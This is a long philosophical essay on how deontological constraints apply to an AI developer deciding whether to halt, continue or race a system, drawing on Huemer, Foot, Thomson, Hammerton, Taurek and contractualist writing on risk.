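In late July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the United States government, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei was among the first 1,134 to sign, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wanted the means to slow down later and didn't call for a slowdown now, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

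In September, Amodei went further. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting", and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. By November, thezvi was complaining in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators hadn't received the full access promised, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect.

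OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal that month. Developers would agree on a limit to their models' capability and not cross it until they could monitor AI behaviour better. He suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI published its own figures, although this revealed its progress to competitors. Exame notes that no company has yet agreed to such a limit, that companies test on different data, and that later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing its score on this measure.

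Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) claimed in July that no single company could risk slowing down alone. Two companies then did so, but only for weeks at a time.

A developer cannot choose a joint slowdown alone, but it can try to arrange one. Suppose the developer in the example offers its rival a pause that outsiders could verify. If the rival accepts, neither company releases its system, and if not, the developer races as before. But the rival could use the delay to release first.

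Let *a* be the probability of agreement and *b* the probability that the rival releases first. The total risk of catastrophe, in millionths, is 2*b* + (1 − *a* − *b*), or 1 − *a* + *b*. Making the offer is therefore safer than racing at once if agreement is more likely than being overtaken. If *a* is 30% and *b* is 10%, the risk is 0.8 in a million, or 6,400 expected deaths instead of 8,000. The developer then races only 60% of the time, so the 10 people whom racing would harm have a 40% chance of escaping that harm.

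A developer that has never made such an offer can't easily claim that racing was its least harmful option. But if the rival refuses, or it is too late to ask, the developer is left with halting, continuing or racing ahead. That is true even if the developer is to blame for being too late.

### A smaller harm can still be wrong

The least harmful means may still be impermissible. Suppose Thomson's surgeon takes one of the healthy young man's kidneys without his consent to save one patient. This is much less harmful than killing him to save five, but the surgeon still may not do it. The necessity condition can rule out a harm that might otherwise have been justified, but meeting it is not enough to justify a harm.

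Suppose the developer finds a fourth option, which is to run the service only for the 20 people who depend on it. This would seriously harm 3 people, so it looks better than HALT, which leaves 20 seriously harmed. But if all 20 are like Ines, the developer only allows their harm by halting, whereas it does harm to the 3 by running the limited service. "Less harmful" can mean that fewer people come to harm, which favors the limited service, or that the developer does less of the harm, which favors HALT. A deontologist might have to choose HALT even though more people would suffer.

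It matters who the 3 are. If they are among the 20 and nobody can tell which, closing the service to outsiders instead of halting reduces each user's chance of serious harm from 100% to 15%. The developer could ask the 20 whether they accept this, and they would have good reason to agree. If the 3 are strangers about whom the system spreads damaging lies, the same choice protects Ines but harms 3 people who get nothing in return.

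### Huemer's two dials

A partial measure can also look different depending on how we divide up a company's actions. OpenAI's 11-day pause looks like halting on its own, but it looks more like a careful way of continuing if we include the restart. It would be strange if the pause and the restart were each permissible or wrong merely because of where we drew the line between them.

In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) argues that deontologists can't avoid this kind of problem. He defines weak deontology as the view that some ways of harming a person are wrong even when they bring others a greater benefit of a comparable kind. Absolutists and moderates both accept this, since moderates permit such harm only when much more is at stake.

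Mary works in a prison where guards are unjustly torturing two prisoners, A and B, with electric current. She can't stop the torture, but she can reach two dials. The first raises A's pain by one level and lowers B's by two. The second raises B's pain by one and lowers A's by two. She turns the first dial and then the second.

| | A's pain | B's pain |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 |
| After the first dial | 4 | 1 |
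| After both dials | 2 | 2 |

Turning the first dial hurts A to help B. A has a right not to suffer more torture, and the larger benefit to B doesn't remove that right. Turning the second dial hurts B to help A, so it seems wrong for the same reason. Yet turning both dials reduces both prisoners' pain and affects nobody else. If a single dial had lowered both from 3 to 2, Mary should surely have turned it.

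Huemer relies on two principles. The first is that if one act is wrong, and a second act is wrong given that someone does the first, then it is wrong to do both. The words "given that" are needed for cases like a bomb that explodes unless someone cuts the red and blue wires at the same time. Cutting either wire alone is wrong, but cutting the blue one is right if the red one is being cut too. Mary's dials are different, because turning the second hurts B whether or not she has turned the first.

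His other principle is that whether behaviour is permissible can't depend on whether we count it as one act or two. This prevents a deontologist from approving of "turning both dials" as a single act while condemning each turn. Huemer concludes that weak deontology wrongly forbids Mary to help the prisoners. Consequentialists avoid this problem because they approve of each turn as well as the pair, though he admits that their view has other counterintuitive results.

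### A way out for the deontologist

One reply is that the second dial doesn't harm B, because he still ends up with less pain than he started with. Huemer answers with the case of Jane, who finds a prisoner on a faulty torture machine whose current is falling. She turns the current up, so his pain falls more slowly. She is still torturing him, even though his pain is lower than before.

Another reply is that the second dial compensates A for the first. But someone who has stolen $100 from one person may not steal $50 from another to help repay it.

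Consent looks more promising, since A might agree to Mary turning the first dial if she also turns the second. But A could refuse and ask her to turn only the second dial, which would leave him at level 1. B could likewise insist that she turn only the first. Mary would then have to leave both people at level 3, although both would rather be at level 2.

A deontologist's best reply is probably that the constraint doesn't forbid an act if it is part of a plan that leaves everyone affected better off. Huemer considers a version of this and calls it ad hoc, but it fits Nozick's reason for not punishing the innocent man, which is that nobody else's gain could make up for his loss. Mary's plan takes one level of relief from A and gives him two, so she isn't sacrificing him for B. The first turn is permissible only as part of the plan, much as a surgeon may cut a patient open only if she means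 to finish the operation. This verdict is the same however many acts we count, because it depends on what the whole plan does to each person.

Huemer gives two cases against it. In one, Mary finds A at level 4 and B at level 1 and can't remember whether she or another guard turned the first dial. He finds it implausible that she would have to find out before touching the second. But deontologists often care about who did what. A nurse who can't remember whether she or a colleague promised to sit with a patient should find out, even though the patient's needs are the same either way.

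In his other case, Mary turns only the first dial, then meets the same prisoners ten years later in another prison and turns only the second. Both turns seem wrong, and he asks why a delay of one second should be any different. The deontologist can answer that Mary's plan matters, not the length of the delay. When she turned the first dial in this case, she had no plan to help A, so she only hurt him.

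People who think consent is essential will find this reply hard to accept. Neither prisoner deserves any torture, so each can say that he is entitled to refuse the dial that hurts him. The deontologist has to deny that this entitlement lets one prisoner block a plan that helps both.

### Is a release with protection one option or two?

If this way out works, a developer can make a release permissible by treating it and a safety programme as one option only if it shows that the programme protects the people whom the release would otherwise harm. Suppose the developer combines RACE with treatment for the 10. If the treatment prevents their injuries, the certain harm disappears, as when a drug company adds an ingredient that stops a side effect. If the developer only pays them afterwards, they have still been harmed, and the payment is more like the rescuer's payment for the steak. Spending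 money on other people doesn't answer the complaint of the 10.

Astra's release resembles Mary's dials in some ways. It helps programmers but may expose a hospital to cyberattacks, while the safeguards inconvenience programmers and protect the hospital. The comparison is inexact because refusing a programmer's request isn't the kind of harm that a constraint forbids, so only the release needs defending. The safeguards by themselves can't leave the hospital better off than if OpenAI had never released Astra, because they only reduce a danger that the release creates. Giving defenders access might leave it better off, if they repair the hospital's software before attackers find the flaws.

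The order of events also matters. OpenAI restarted its largest training run after putting new security requirements in place. A company that releases a model first and promises safeguards later is like Mary turning the first dial and promising to come back for the second. If a guard drags her away in between, A is left at level 4. A company might likewise abandon its promise when a competitor gets ahead, unless it has already paid for the safeguards or given an outsider the power to enforce the promise.

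## If every option breaks a constraint, should the developer break the fewest?

Suppose the developer has looked for milder options and found none, so it must halt, continue or race ahead. Suppose also that all 20 people whom HALT would harm are like Karl, who was well until he came to depend on one of the service's companion characters. If halting does harm to people like Karl, the developer can't keep every constraint by withdrawing its system.

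### The tram driver and the judge

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagines the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer it from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track he enters. Foot thinks we should say without hesitation that he should steer towards the one man.

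She contrasts him with a judge who, like the authorities in Nozick's example, can stop a riot only by framing an innocent man for a crime and having him executed. The rioters hold five hostages, so one man would die instead of five, as in the tram case, yet most people are appalled by the idea. Corruption of the court can't be the whole reason, because people are still horrified if a private citizen kills the innocent man and passes him off as the criminal.

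The doctrine of double effect offers one explanation. The driver foresees the man's death but does not need it, so his plan still works if the man finds a foothold in the side of the tunnel and survives. The judge needs his man dead, and if the hanging fails he has to find another way to kill him. Foot once thought that arguments like this settled the matter in favour of the doctrine, but by 1967 she had come to think that the two men face different kinds of duty, and that this matters much more than what they intend.

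The driver has a duty not to injure the five and a duty not to injure the one. Foot calls these negative duties, or duties not to do something to people. He can't fulfil both, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge has a negative duty not to injure the innocent man, but his duty to rescue the hostages is a positive one, a duty to give aid. Foot thinks negative duties are generally stricter. Even parents, who have the strictest duty of aid, may not commit murder to get food for their starving children. So the judge must refuse, even though more people will die.

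If HALT and CONTINUE both do harm, a developer choosing between them is in the driver's position. On Foot's view it should halt, and injure 20 people instead of 100. The rival's release is more like the riot, because protecting people from somebody else's system is a form of aid. The developer therefore can't simply subtract the rival's danger from the injuries it does itself.

Thomson agrees that the driver kills somebody either way. Everyone she asked said he may turn, but some thought he must, while others were uneasy about his turning at all. *Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021) quotes her earlier article from 1976, which sums up Foot's reasoning that the duty not to kill five is surely more stringent than the duty not to kill one, so the driver faces "no real conflict" and must turn. Thomson's own intuition was that he may turn but doesn't have to.

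It is hard to accept the same about the developer. If halting is optional, the developer may harm 100 people when it could have harmed 20, without having to give a reason. One can sympathise with a driver who can't bring himself to steer at a man he can see, but a company deserves less sympathy when its board has time to meet and discuss the decision.

In 1985 Thomson also considered a more exact principle, that someone who must choose "here and now" between an act that will kill five people and another that will kill one ought, other things being equal, to choose the one that kills fewer. She left open whether this is true in general and claimed only that he may choose that act. The words "here and now" exclude harms the agent has already set in motion. They also leave unclear what to do when one option does harm today and the other over the following year, which is a common situation for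 a company.

### Four ways to read a constraint

In *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, Hammerton (2020) sets out four rules that deontologists might have in mind when they accept a constraint. He states them for promises but thinks every constraint, including the one against killing, has the same four versions.

The strict rule is never to break a promise. The ability rule is never to break a promise one can keep. The fewest-overall rule is to break as few of one's own promises as possible. The fewest-now rule is to break as few of one's own promises as possible at each moment.

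All four rules are genuine constraints. For example, Sylvia has promised to be at a friend's birthday party at two o'clock, and she has just hailed the last taxi. Two strangers need it to keep similar promises at the other end of town. If she lets them have it, one person will break a promise instead of two. Under each rule, she should still take the taxi herself, because she isn't responsible for keeping the strangers' promises.

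The rules give different answers when Sylvia's own promises conflict. In one case, she has made comparable promises to Asha, Beth and César, all due now, and she can keep either the promises to Asha and Beth or the promise to César. In the other case, the promise to César is due now and the promises to Asha and Beth are due next week. Because of an unforeseen complication, she can again keep either the promise to César or the other two.

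| Rule | All three promises due now | César's due now, the others next week |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Both options are wrong | Both options are wrong |
| Ability | No verdict | No verdict |
| Fewest overall | Keep the promises to Asha and Beth | Keep the promises to Asha and Beth |
| Fewest now | Keep the promises to Asha and Beth | Keep the promise to César |

The ability rule gives no answer because Sylvia can't keep all three promises. (If we say that she can keep each one taken singly, the ability rule gives the same answers as the strict rule.) A defender of the strict rule might try to escape the second dilemma by arguing that Sylvia breaks no promise today if she keeps her promise to César. Hammerton replies that the defender would also need a rule against making it certain that one will break promises later, and the two rules together would put Sylvia back in the dilemma.

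Under the strict rule, the developer acts wrongly whatever it does, so it faces a genuine moral dilemma. Under the ability rule, the constraint doesn't apply, because the developer can't avoid harming somebody. The other two are what this discussion will call minimising rules, since they tell an agent to break a constraint as few times as possible, counting only the agent's own acts. (Hammerton calls them maximizing rules, because they require people to achieve as much of something as they can.)

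The minimising rules can give different answers about halting. Suppose CONTINUE harms two people a week for 50 weeks, while HALT harms 20 people in the first week. The fewest-overall rule favours HALT, by 20 to 100. But in any given week continuing harms two people and halting harms 20, so under the fewest-now rule the developer should continue every week until it has harmed all 100. Hammerton accepts that the fewest-now rule needs a further rule about the future, because otherwise Sylvia could skip an easy precaution that would stop her from breaking a promise tomorrow. But if avoiding harm now always takes priority over avoiding harm later, the developer should still continue, even with that further rule.

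### How many constraints does racing break?

Under the fewest-overall rule, the developer still has to decide what to count. If only harm that is sure to happen breaks a constraint, RACE breaks the fewest, because it harms 10 people while HALT harms 20 and CONTINUE harms 100. If exposing a person to a one-in-a-million chance of being killed also breaks a constraint, RACE breaks one for everybody alive, and HALT breaks the fewest.

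Even if an exposure is so slight that it should count for much less than a certain harm, it can still change the answer. There are 8 billion exposures, so RACE does worse than HALT as soon as each one counts for more than an 800-millionth of a certain harm.

A deontologist needs a good reason to ignore the exposures altogether. If exposures never counted, the fewest-overall rule would favour RACE even without a rival. The developer would then endanger everyone's life in order to seriously harm 10 people instead of 20, which hardly anyone would accept. Unruh's principle avoids this result because, without a rival, RACE would raise everyone's risk. With the rival, the principle gives the developer some grounds for counting 10 people rather than 8 billion.

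### Rules that give no advice

Hammerton objects that the strict and ability rules leave Sylvia without advice when she ought to have some. Knowing that both her options are wrong doesn't help her choose between them, and neither does a rule that doesn't apply to her case.

He doesn't claim that morality always has an answer. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and threatens to have both killed if she refuses. If nothing favours either child, she may have no moral reason to pick one over the other. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to choose between looking after his widowed mother and joining the Resistance. The student's difficulty may be that the two claims can't be measured against each other.

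In Sylvia's cases, however, two people have a claim on one side and one on the other, so her options aren't evenly balanced. The promises are also comparable, so she can weigh them. In real life she would usually have a third option, breaking all three promises. Everyone can agree that she shouldn't do that, yet under the strict rule it is wrong just as the other two options are, and under the ability rule it is neither right nor wrong.

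Companies have a similar third option. An indecisive developer might keep the system running until it has harmed the 100, and then withdraw it and harm the 20 as well. That is clearly worse than either HALT or CONTINUE, and any acceptable reading of the constraint must allow that judgment.

A defender of the strict rule could answer that wrongs come in degrees, and surely breaking three promises is worse than breaking one. But the defender would have to add something to the rule, because it only forbids acts and includes no measure of how bad each one is and no guidance on what to do about it.

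### A second rule for the person who will do wrong anyway

An obvious fix is to add a second rule for people who can't keep the first. Sylvia must not break promises, but if she is going to break some anyway, she should break as few as possible. Logicians call this second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. Similarly, a man shouldn't lie to his friend, but if he is going to, he should tell a lie that won't cost her money.

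Hammerton goes through the possible combinations. If the second rule overrides the strict rule whenever they conflict, Sylvia gets the same verdicts as she would from a minimising rule alone, so he thinks the strict rule is redundant. The same happens if the second rule fills the gap left by the ability rule.

A contrary-to-duty obligation is different because it doesn't cancel the first duty. If Sylvia keeps two promises and breaks the one to César, she does what she should, given that she can't keep them all, but she still wrongs César. Hammerton's first objection is that such obligations seem to lead to paradox. The man can't tell his friend a harmless lie without lying, so if he ought to tell a harmless lie, it seems to follow that he ought to lie. Logicians still disagree about how serious this problem is.

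Hammerton's other complaint is about when Sylvia does wrong. If it is her own fault that she can't keep every promise, then she did something wrong earlier, such as making promises she should have known would clash. Under the fewest-overall rule, that earlier act was wrong, and breaking her promise to César now is right. Hammerton imagines confessing to a friend that he will soon have to break a promise to her because he failed to do what was needed to keep it. She blames him, he apologises and offers to make it up to her, and she forgives him. When he does break the promise, further guilt seems out of place. Similarly, someone who writes a program to steal from a bank account, and can't switch it off, does wrong when he sets it running, not when the money leaves the account.

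This fits part of the developer's history. If it designed its companion characters so that users like Karl would drop their friends, that was probably the main wrong, and it happened long before anyone considered halting. But nobody has settled the matter with Karl in advance. He may not know that he has anything to forgive until the character disappears. And if the dependence was nobody's fault, there was no earlier wrong. The fewest-overall rule would then imply that the developer never did anything wrong, although it seriously harmed 20 people.

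Hammerton also considers saying that Sylvia acts wrongly twice, first by making promises that clash and then by breaking one. He rejects this because it blames her twice for one mistake. But suppose two men each promise to collect two friends from different hospitals at the same hour, knowing that they can't be in both places. One of the first man's friends goes home early, so he lets nobody down. The second man leaves a friend waiting. The two men were equally reckless, but it still seems natural to say that the second has done something to his friend that the first hasn't done to anyone. Hammerton could answer that the second man's original mistake merely turned out to harm someone. That description is possible, but the friend could reasonably find it evasive.

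### Can the right choice still be wrong?

Christa Johnson goes further in separating what an agent ought to do from whether the agent acts wrongly. In *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019), she rejects the view that people may break a constraint whenever this reduces the total number of times they break it. She thinks constraints apply to a particular agent at a particular time. Hammerton reports that she accepts the strict rule, so Sylvia acts wrongly whatever she does when all three promises are due at once. Johnson adds that Sylvia *ought* to break one promise rather than two, because the balance of moral reasons supports it.

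We normally assume that what someone ought to do, all things considered, is the right thing to do. Johnson admits that denying this is counterintuitive, but she gives two reasons to deny it. First, anyone who accepts constraints should connect acting wrongly with breaking them, and in conflicts like Sylvia's the balance of reasons requires breaking one. Second, calling an act wrong is useful because it marks the cases in which guilt is appropriate, and Sylvia should feel guilty about César even if she made the best choice she could.

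Hammerton thinks neither reason is good enough. A minimising rule also connects wrongness with breaking the constraint, if we date the breach to the earlier mistake. On guilt, he again relies on the friend who has already forgiven him.

His second answer is weaker, because it depends on a friend who knew what was coming and accepted an apology. Most people who are about to suffer from a company's decision neither know what is coming nor have accepted an apology. But Johnson's view has a problem too. If an engineer asks whether the company should halt, and is told that it should but that halting is wrong, she may reasonably ask what "wrong" adds. Johnson can reply that it guides how the company regards the 20 afterwards, because an executive who thinks he has done nothing wrong is likely to move on to the next product untroubled.

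If the harms all happen at once, these disagreements don't affect the choice between HALT and CONTINUE. A deontologist who accepts a minimising rule will advise halting, and so will one who adds a second rule to the strict one. Johnson's reasoning about Sylvia also leads to halting. The three positions differ on whether the developer wrongs the 20 by halting.

### Does counting breaches lead to consequentialism?

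Many deontologists will dislike a minimising rule, even if it gives good advice. Hammerton notes that Nozick dismissed such rules as gimmicky. They look a lot like consequentialism with a narrower goal. An ordinary consequentialist who cared about promises would want as few broken promises in the world as possible, and would tell Sylvia to give up her taxi. An agent-relative consequentialist thinks each person has her own goal, so Sylvia should aim not to break promises herself, and each of the strangers should aim for the same in their own case.

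Hammerton argues that if constraints are minimising rules, agent-relative consequentialism probably explains them best. When morality requires people to achieve as much of something as they can, it is natural to suppose that the thing is valuable and that its value explains the requirement. He grants that a deontologist could accept the rule but deny that the thing is valuable. Some philosophers doubt that anything can be good relative to one person in the required sense, and if they are right, the consequentialist explanation fails. He thinks the debate on this point may end in a stalemate.

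Douglas Portmore's broader definition of consequentialism would break the stalemate. As Hammerton reports it, a theory is consequentialist if all its moral reasons are reasons to bring about some outcomes rather than others, whether or not it calls those outcomes good. By that definition, anybody who accepts a minimising rule accepts a consequentialist account of constraints. Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* (2021) argues that constraints fit better into an agent-relative form of consequentialism than into the usual picture of them as limits on the pursuit of goals. Hammerton calls the definition controversial, and deontologists whom it reclassifies as consequentialists may well prefer the older one.

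She also has a better reply, which is to question part of Hammerton's claim that the strict or ability rule adds neither verdicts nor explanations to a minimising rule. The part about explanations is doubtful. César is relying on Sylvia, and that is why she shouldn't let him down. If she lets Asha and Beth down, two people have the same complaint, which is a reason to disappoint César instead. This explanation counts people without treating Sylvia's record as valuable and hers to protect. It also sounds more like what the 100 would say, since they would be puzzled to hear that the problem with CONTINUE was its effect on the company's record.

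### Drawing lots

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that it is better to wrong one person than two. Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) is the classic statement of the opposite view, that when people have comparable things at stake and nothing else distinguishes them, it is wrong to decide by favouring the larger group. On this view, adding up people's losses treats them as containers for something valuable, and no single person suffers the total.

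The dispute is older than his article. Foot described a doctor with enough of a scarce drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each, and she thought the doctor must save the five. Elizabeth Anscombe replied in "Who is Wronged?", a short note in the same issue of the *Oxford Review*, that none of the five could claim to be owed the drug. All six could complain if the doctor poured it away, but a doctor who gives it to the one patient has used it to save somebody who needed it. Anscombe agreed that the greater number was a good reason to help the five, but she denied that the doctor would do anything wrong by not acting on it.

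A doctor who doesn't decide by numbers still needs some way to choose. Hammerton describes two kinds of lottery, using a flood in which a rescuer can save either one person or ten others. The method people associate with Taurek is to toss a fair coin, which gives everybody a one-half chance. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, think he has been misread, and that he cared a great deal about equal chances but didn't endorse a principle requiring them. The other method, which Hammerton credits to Timmermann (2004), in *The individualist lottery*, gives each group a chance in proportion to its size, so the one person has a 1/11 chance and the ten have a 10/11 chance.

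The developer could use either lottery to choose between HALT and CONTINUE. A coin flip gives each option a chance of one half. For the weighted lottery, the developer could put the names of all 120 people in a hat, draw one, and choose the option that spares that person. (This assumes nobody is in both groups.) HALT spares 100 of the 120, so its chance is five sixths.

| How the developer decides | Chance of HALT | Chance of harm for each of the 20 | Chance of harm for each of the 100 | Average number harmed |
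|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the fewest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Equal lottery | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 60 |
| Weighted lottery | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | about 33 |

With RACE as a third option, and counting only certain harm, an equal lottery gives each option a one-third chance of being chosen and each person a two-thirds chance of escaping harm. One way to extend the weighted lottery to three options is to draw a name from all 130 people, rule out the option that would harm that person, and then repeat the draw among the people whom the remaining two options would harm. RACE is then chosen about 65% of the time, HALT 32% and CONTINUE 3%.

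Neither lottery has an obvious way to include the other 8 billion people. Both methods suit people with comparable things at stake, and a one-in-a-million chance of being killed isn't comparable to being sure to suffer a serious injury. If everyone entered on equal terms, the first draw would almost certainly rule out RACE, because so many people would have a ticket.

Hammerton rejects both lotteries because they stray too far from common sense, which is also the main source of support for constraints. He notes that many deontologists, including Kamm, think the numbers should count. Flipping a coin is especially hard to defend when the groups are very unequal in size. The philosopher John T. Sanders explains that on Taurek's view, a rescuer who could save either one person or ten billion should still give everybody an even chance, unless there is some special reason to favour one side.

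Lotteries have the advantage of giving small groups some hope. If a company always harms the fewest people, the smaller group loses whenever two groups of users have conflicting interests. People who rely on an unpopular model, as GPT-4o's last users did, might lose every time, whereas a weighted lottery would occasionally spare them. The 20 could fairly ask for such a lottery, but it would carry a one-in-six chance of harming 100 people instead.

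That consequence is harder to defend when the developer is doing harm than when it is giving help. Anscombe's five patients have no complaint, because nobody owed them the drug. The 100 do have a claim against the developer not to be injured, just as each man on the track has one against the driver. Thomson notes that Taurek was writing about whom to save, and she isn't sure he would have told the driver to toss a coin. If the developer drew lots and CONTINUE won, it would have to justify itself to 100 people instead of 20. It could tell them that the draw was fair, but none of them had agreed to take part in it.

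## How can certain harm to a few be compared with a small chance of killing everyone?

Counting people works for HALT and CONTINUE because both do the same kind of harm. RACE both injures people and exposes everyone to a chance of being killed, so adding up its breaches tells us very little. A man who breaks a promise and somebody's leg has committed two wrongs, and nobody would judge his behaviour by that number. Deontologists therefore have to weigh wrongs as well as count them. (Suppose, as before, that all 20 people whom HALT harms are like Karl, so that halting does harm too.)

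### Heavier and lighter duties

W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that people have several basic duties, including duties to keep promises, make amends, help others and not injure them. Each duty binds unless a weightier one conflicts with it. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend should miss the appointment if she can help the victims of a road accident she comes across. Like Foot after him, Ross generally put not injuring people ahead of helping them, but he had no formula for comparing duties. He thought we have to decide hard cases by looking closely at the details and using our judgment.

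People probably do make many moral decisions by judgment, but judgment comes from practice, and nobody has practice weighing a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

In a 1985 article on duty and self-sacrifice, Kamm distinguished two tests of how stringent a duty is. The first is how much a person must give up to fulfil it, and the second is whether it takes precedence over a conflicting duty. The tests can rank duties differently. A bodyguard may have to risk his life for his client but not for strangers, so his duty to the client is stronger by the first test. But if he could save either the client or 100 strangers, at no risk to himself, perhaps he should save the strangers.

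By the first test, the duty not to injure the 10 is very stringent. A toymaker who learns that a doll will blind 10 children must recall it, even if that bankrupts him. It is harder to say how much the developer must give up to avoid risking catastrophe. No one expects a baker to close because his van gives one neighbour a one-in-a-million chance of being killed, though we might expect it if the van endangered everyone on Earth. So the answer depends on whether we consider the people at risk individually or together. The second test doesn't help, because the dispute is about which duty takes precedence.

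How stringent a duty is depends on more than the size of the harm. Lazar and Graham (2019) point out in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options* that it also matters whether someone intends the harm. But intention doesn't distinguish between RACE's two harms, because the developer needs neither the injuries nor the danger to achieve its aim.

Kamm also explains why rights are stringent. If morality permits others to harm us in very few circumstances, we are more inviolable, and she thinks this gives us a higher moral status. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that people also have saveability, a kind of importance that is greater the more others may do to save them. Forbidding RACE would make the 10 more inviolable and everybody else less saveable. Burri (2015), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, accepts Kagan's objection and defends stringent rights differently.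 She argues that rational beings who plan their own lives need authority over their bodies and minds, and that stringent rights give them that authority. But she doesn't think these rights are absolute, so the problem of weighing them remains.

### Complaints before and after the event

Under T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, an act is right if it can be justified to each individual. The agent finds the strongest complaint that any one person could make against each option, and chooses the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of Ann, who will die of an illness unless we treat her, when we could instead spare any number of other people a mild headache. Under contractualism, we should treat Ann however many people would have headaches, because none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as hers.

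We can measure a complaint about a risk either before or after the event. Beforehand, each person whom RACE exposes can object only to a one-in-a-million chance of death, but if the catastrophe happens, each could object to being killed. Scanlon at first judged risky acts by the complaints people would have afterwards. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) argued for judging them by the complaints people have beforehand, and Rüger notes that Scanlon has since changed his position and credited Frick.

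Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full protection and a 0.1% chance of none, so about 1,000 will probably die. The third protects every child except 1,000 whose genes make it ineffective, and we already know who they are.

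If we judge by complaints after the event, we should choose the first vaccine. Some child will die under either of the others, and that child's complaint is stronger than that of any child with a paralysed leg. If we judge by complaints beforehand, the second vaccine is best, because no child can object to more than a 0.1% chance of dying. The third is worst, since 1,000 children can object to certain death.

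Frick defends this by considering a single child. Suppose we are choosing only for Ann, and full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine is certain to give her 8, while the second gives her 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, on average. Anyone who cared about Ann would choose the second, and the same reasoning holds for each of the other 999,999 children. If some of them die, we can tell their parents that we did what was best for each child on the evidence we had, which we couldn't say if we had given them all the first vaccine.

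The developer could say something similar for RACE, since it halves everyone's risk, but not to the 10 people whom it injures.

### Objections to judging beforehand

Rüger replies with a story about 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain makes you choose where he shoots, and he will kill all 26 if you refuse. Zeta's box has ordinary glass, so she dies if he fires at it. If he fires at the other 25 boxes, their thicker glass stops the bullets, but splinters disfigure the people inside, slightly but permanently. A contractualist will spare Zeta, because no one else stands to lose nearly as much.

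Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Rüger gives death a value of 0, disfigurement 9.5 and full health 10. Each hostage's expected value is then 9.62 if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. Firing at the weak box is therefore in every hostage's interest beforehand, and Frick's view favours it even though it kills whoever is inside. But it is hard to see why not knowing who is in the weak box would make preventing 25 scars a good enough reason to let someone die.

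A developer could take advantage of this. If it knows which 10 people RACE will injure, each has a complaint as strong as Karl's. If it doesn't know, each person on Earth has a chance of about one in 800 million of being among them, and so has almost no complaint. The developer would have a reason not to find out. Frick could answer that ignorance excuses a developer only if finding out would cost more than it could fairly be expected to spend, which is roughly what he says about a costly test for the children's genes. That answer would deal with a developer that didn't bother to find out, but it wouldn't save the hostage in the weak box.

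Mahtani argues in *Frege's puzzle and the ex ante Pareto principle* that whether an option is best for everyone beforehand can depend on how we refer to people. "Zeta" has a 25 in 26 chance of surviving a shot at the weak box, while "the person in the weak box" has no chance, even though Zeta may be that person. Mahtani argues that almost every choice of policy allows such rival descriptions.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a complaint only for objective risk, not for our ignorance. This protects the hostage, because whoever is in the weak box is objectively certain to die if the villain fires at it. The proposal is less useful for RACE, because the developer doesn't know whether its system already has a fatal flaw, and so doesn't know whether the objective risk is enormous or almost nothing.

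Frick accepts that his view sometimes gives the wrong answer. A miner called Jones is trapped and will die unless we rescue him. With the same money, we could reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two of them on average. Frick would rescue Jones, since he faces certain death and each of the others faces only a slightly higher risk. But if there are 1,000 other miners, rescuing Jones would lead to 20 more deaths among them on average. Frick concedes that at some number like this his view "goes too far", and he would add other principles, such as a concern for the total loss of life. Rüger finds this ad hoc, and adds that people who judge after the event could use the same principles.

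The numbers are much worse with RACE. Suppose that halting harmed nobody. Each of the 10 would have a far stronger complaint against racing than anyone would have against an extra one-in-a-million chance of death. Frick's view, without the added principles, would therefore favour halting, even though this would add 8,000 expected deaths to spare 10 people a non-fatal injury. A deontologist might well halt anyway, because the rival would be the one imposing the risk. But Frick's view would give the same answer if the risk came from an asteroid that only the developer could deflect.

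*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging a risk before its outcome is known also fails to explain why the victims of useful but risky practices have a claim to compensation. If the tiny risk a driver posed to a pedestrian was justified to her when he set out, he had already answered her complaint before the car hit her.

Judging after the event also has a problem: taken strictly, it would require closing the roads. A country that permits traffic can be sure that some people will die in it, and nobody who would be late for work without it has as strong a complaint as they do. Rüger prefers a version that takes account of how likely the deaths are. In the case of Jones and the 100 miners, he calculates only about a 60% chance that two or more miners will die if we rescue Jones, so he doesn't think that people who judge after the event have to leave Jones to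 die.

### Flying bombs over London

In the summer of 1944, the British government had to decide whether to shift risk from some people to others. Germany was firing V-1 flying bombs at central London, and many fell a few miles short, in the southern suburbs. German intelligence asked its agents in Britain where the bombs were landing, unaware that the British security service controlled those agents. The physicist R. V. Jones, whose parents lived in south London, realised that misleading reports could persuade the Germans that they were overshooting. They would then shorten the range, and more bombs would fall in the outer suburbs and the countryside beyond, where fewer people lived.

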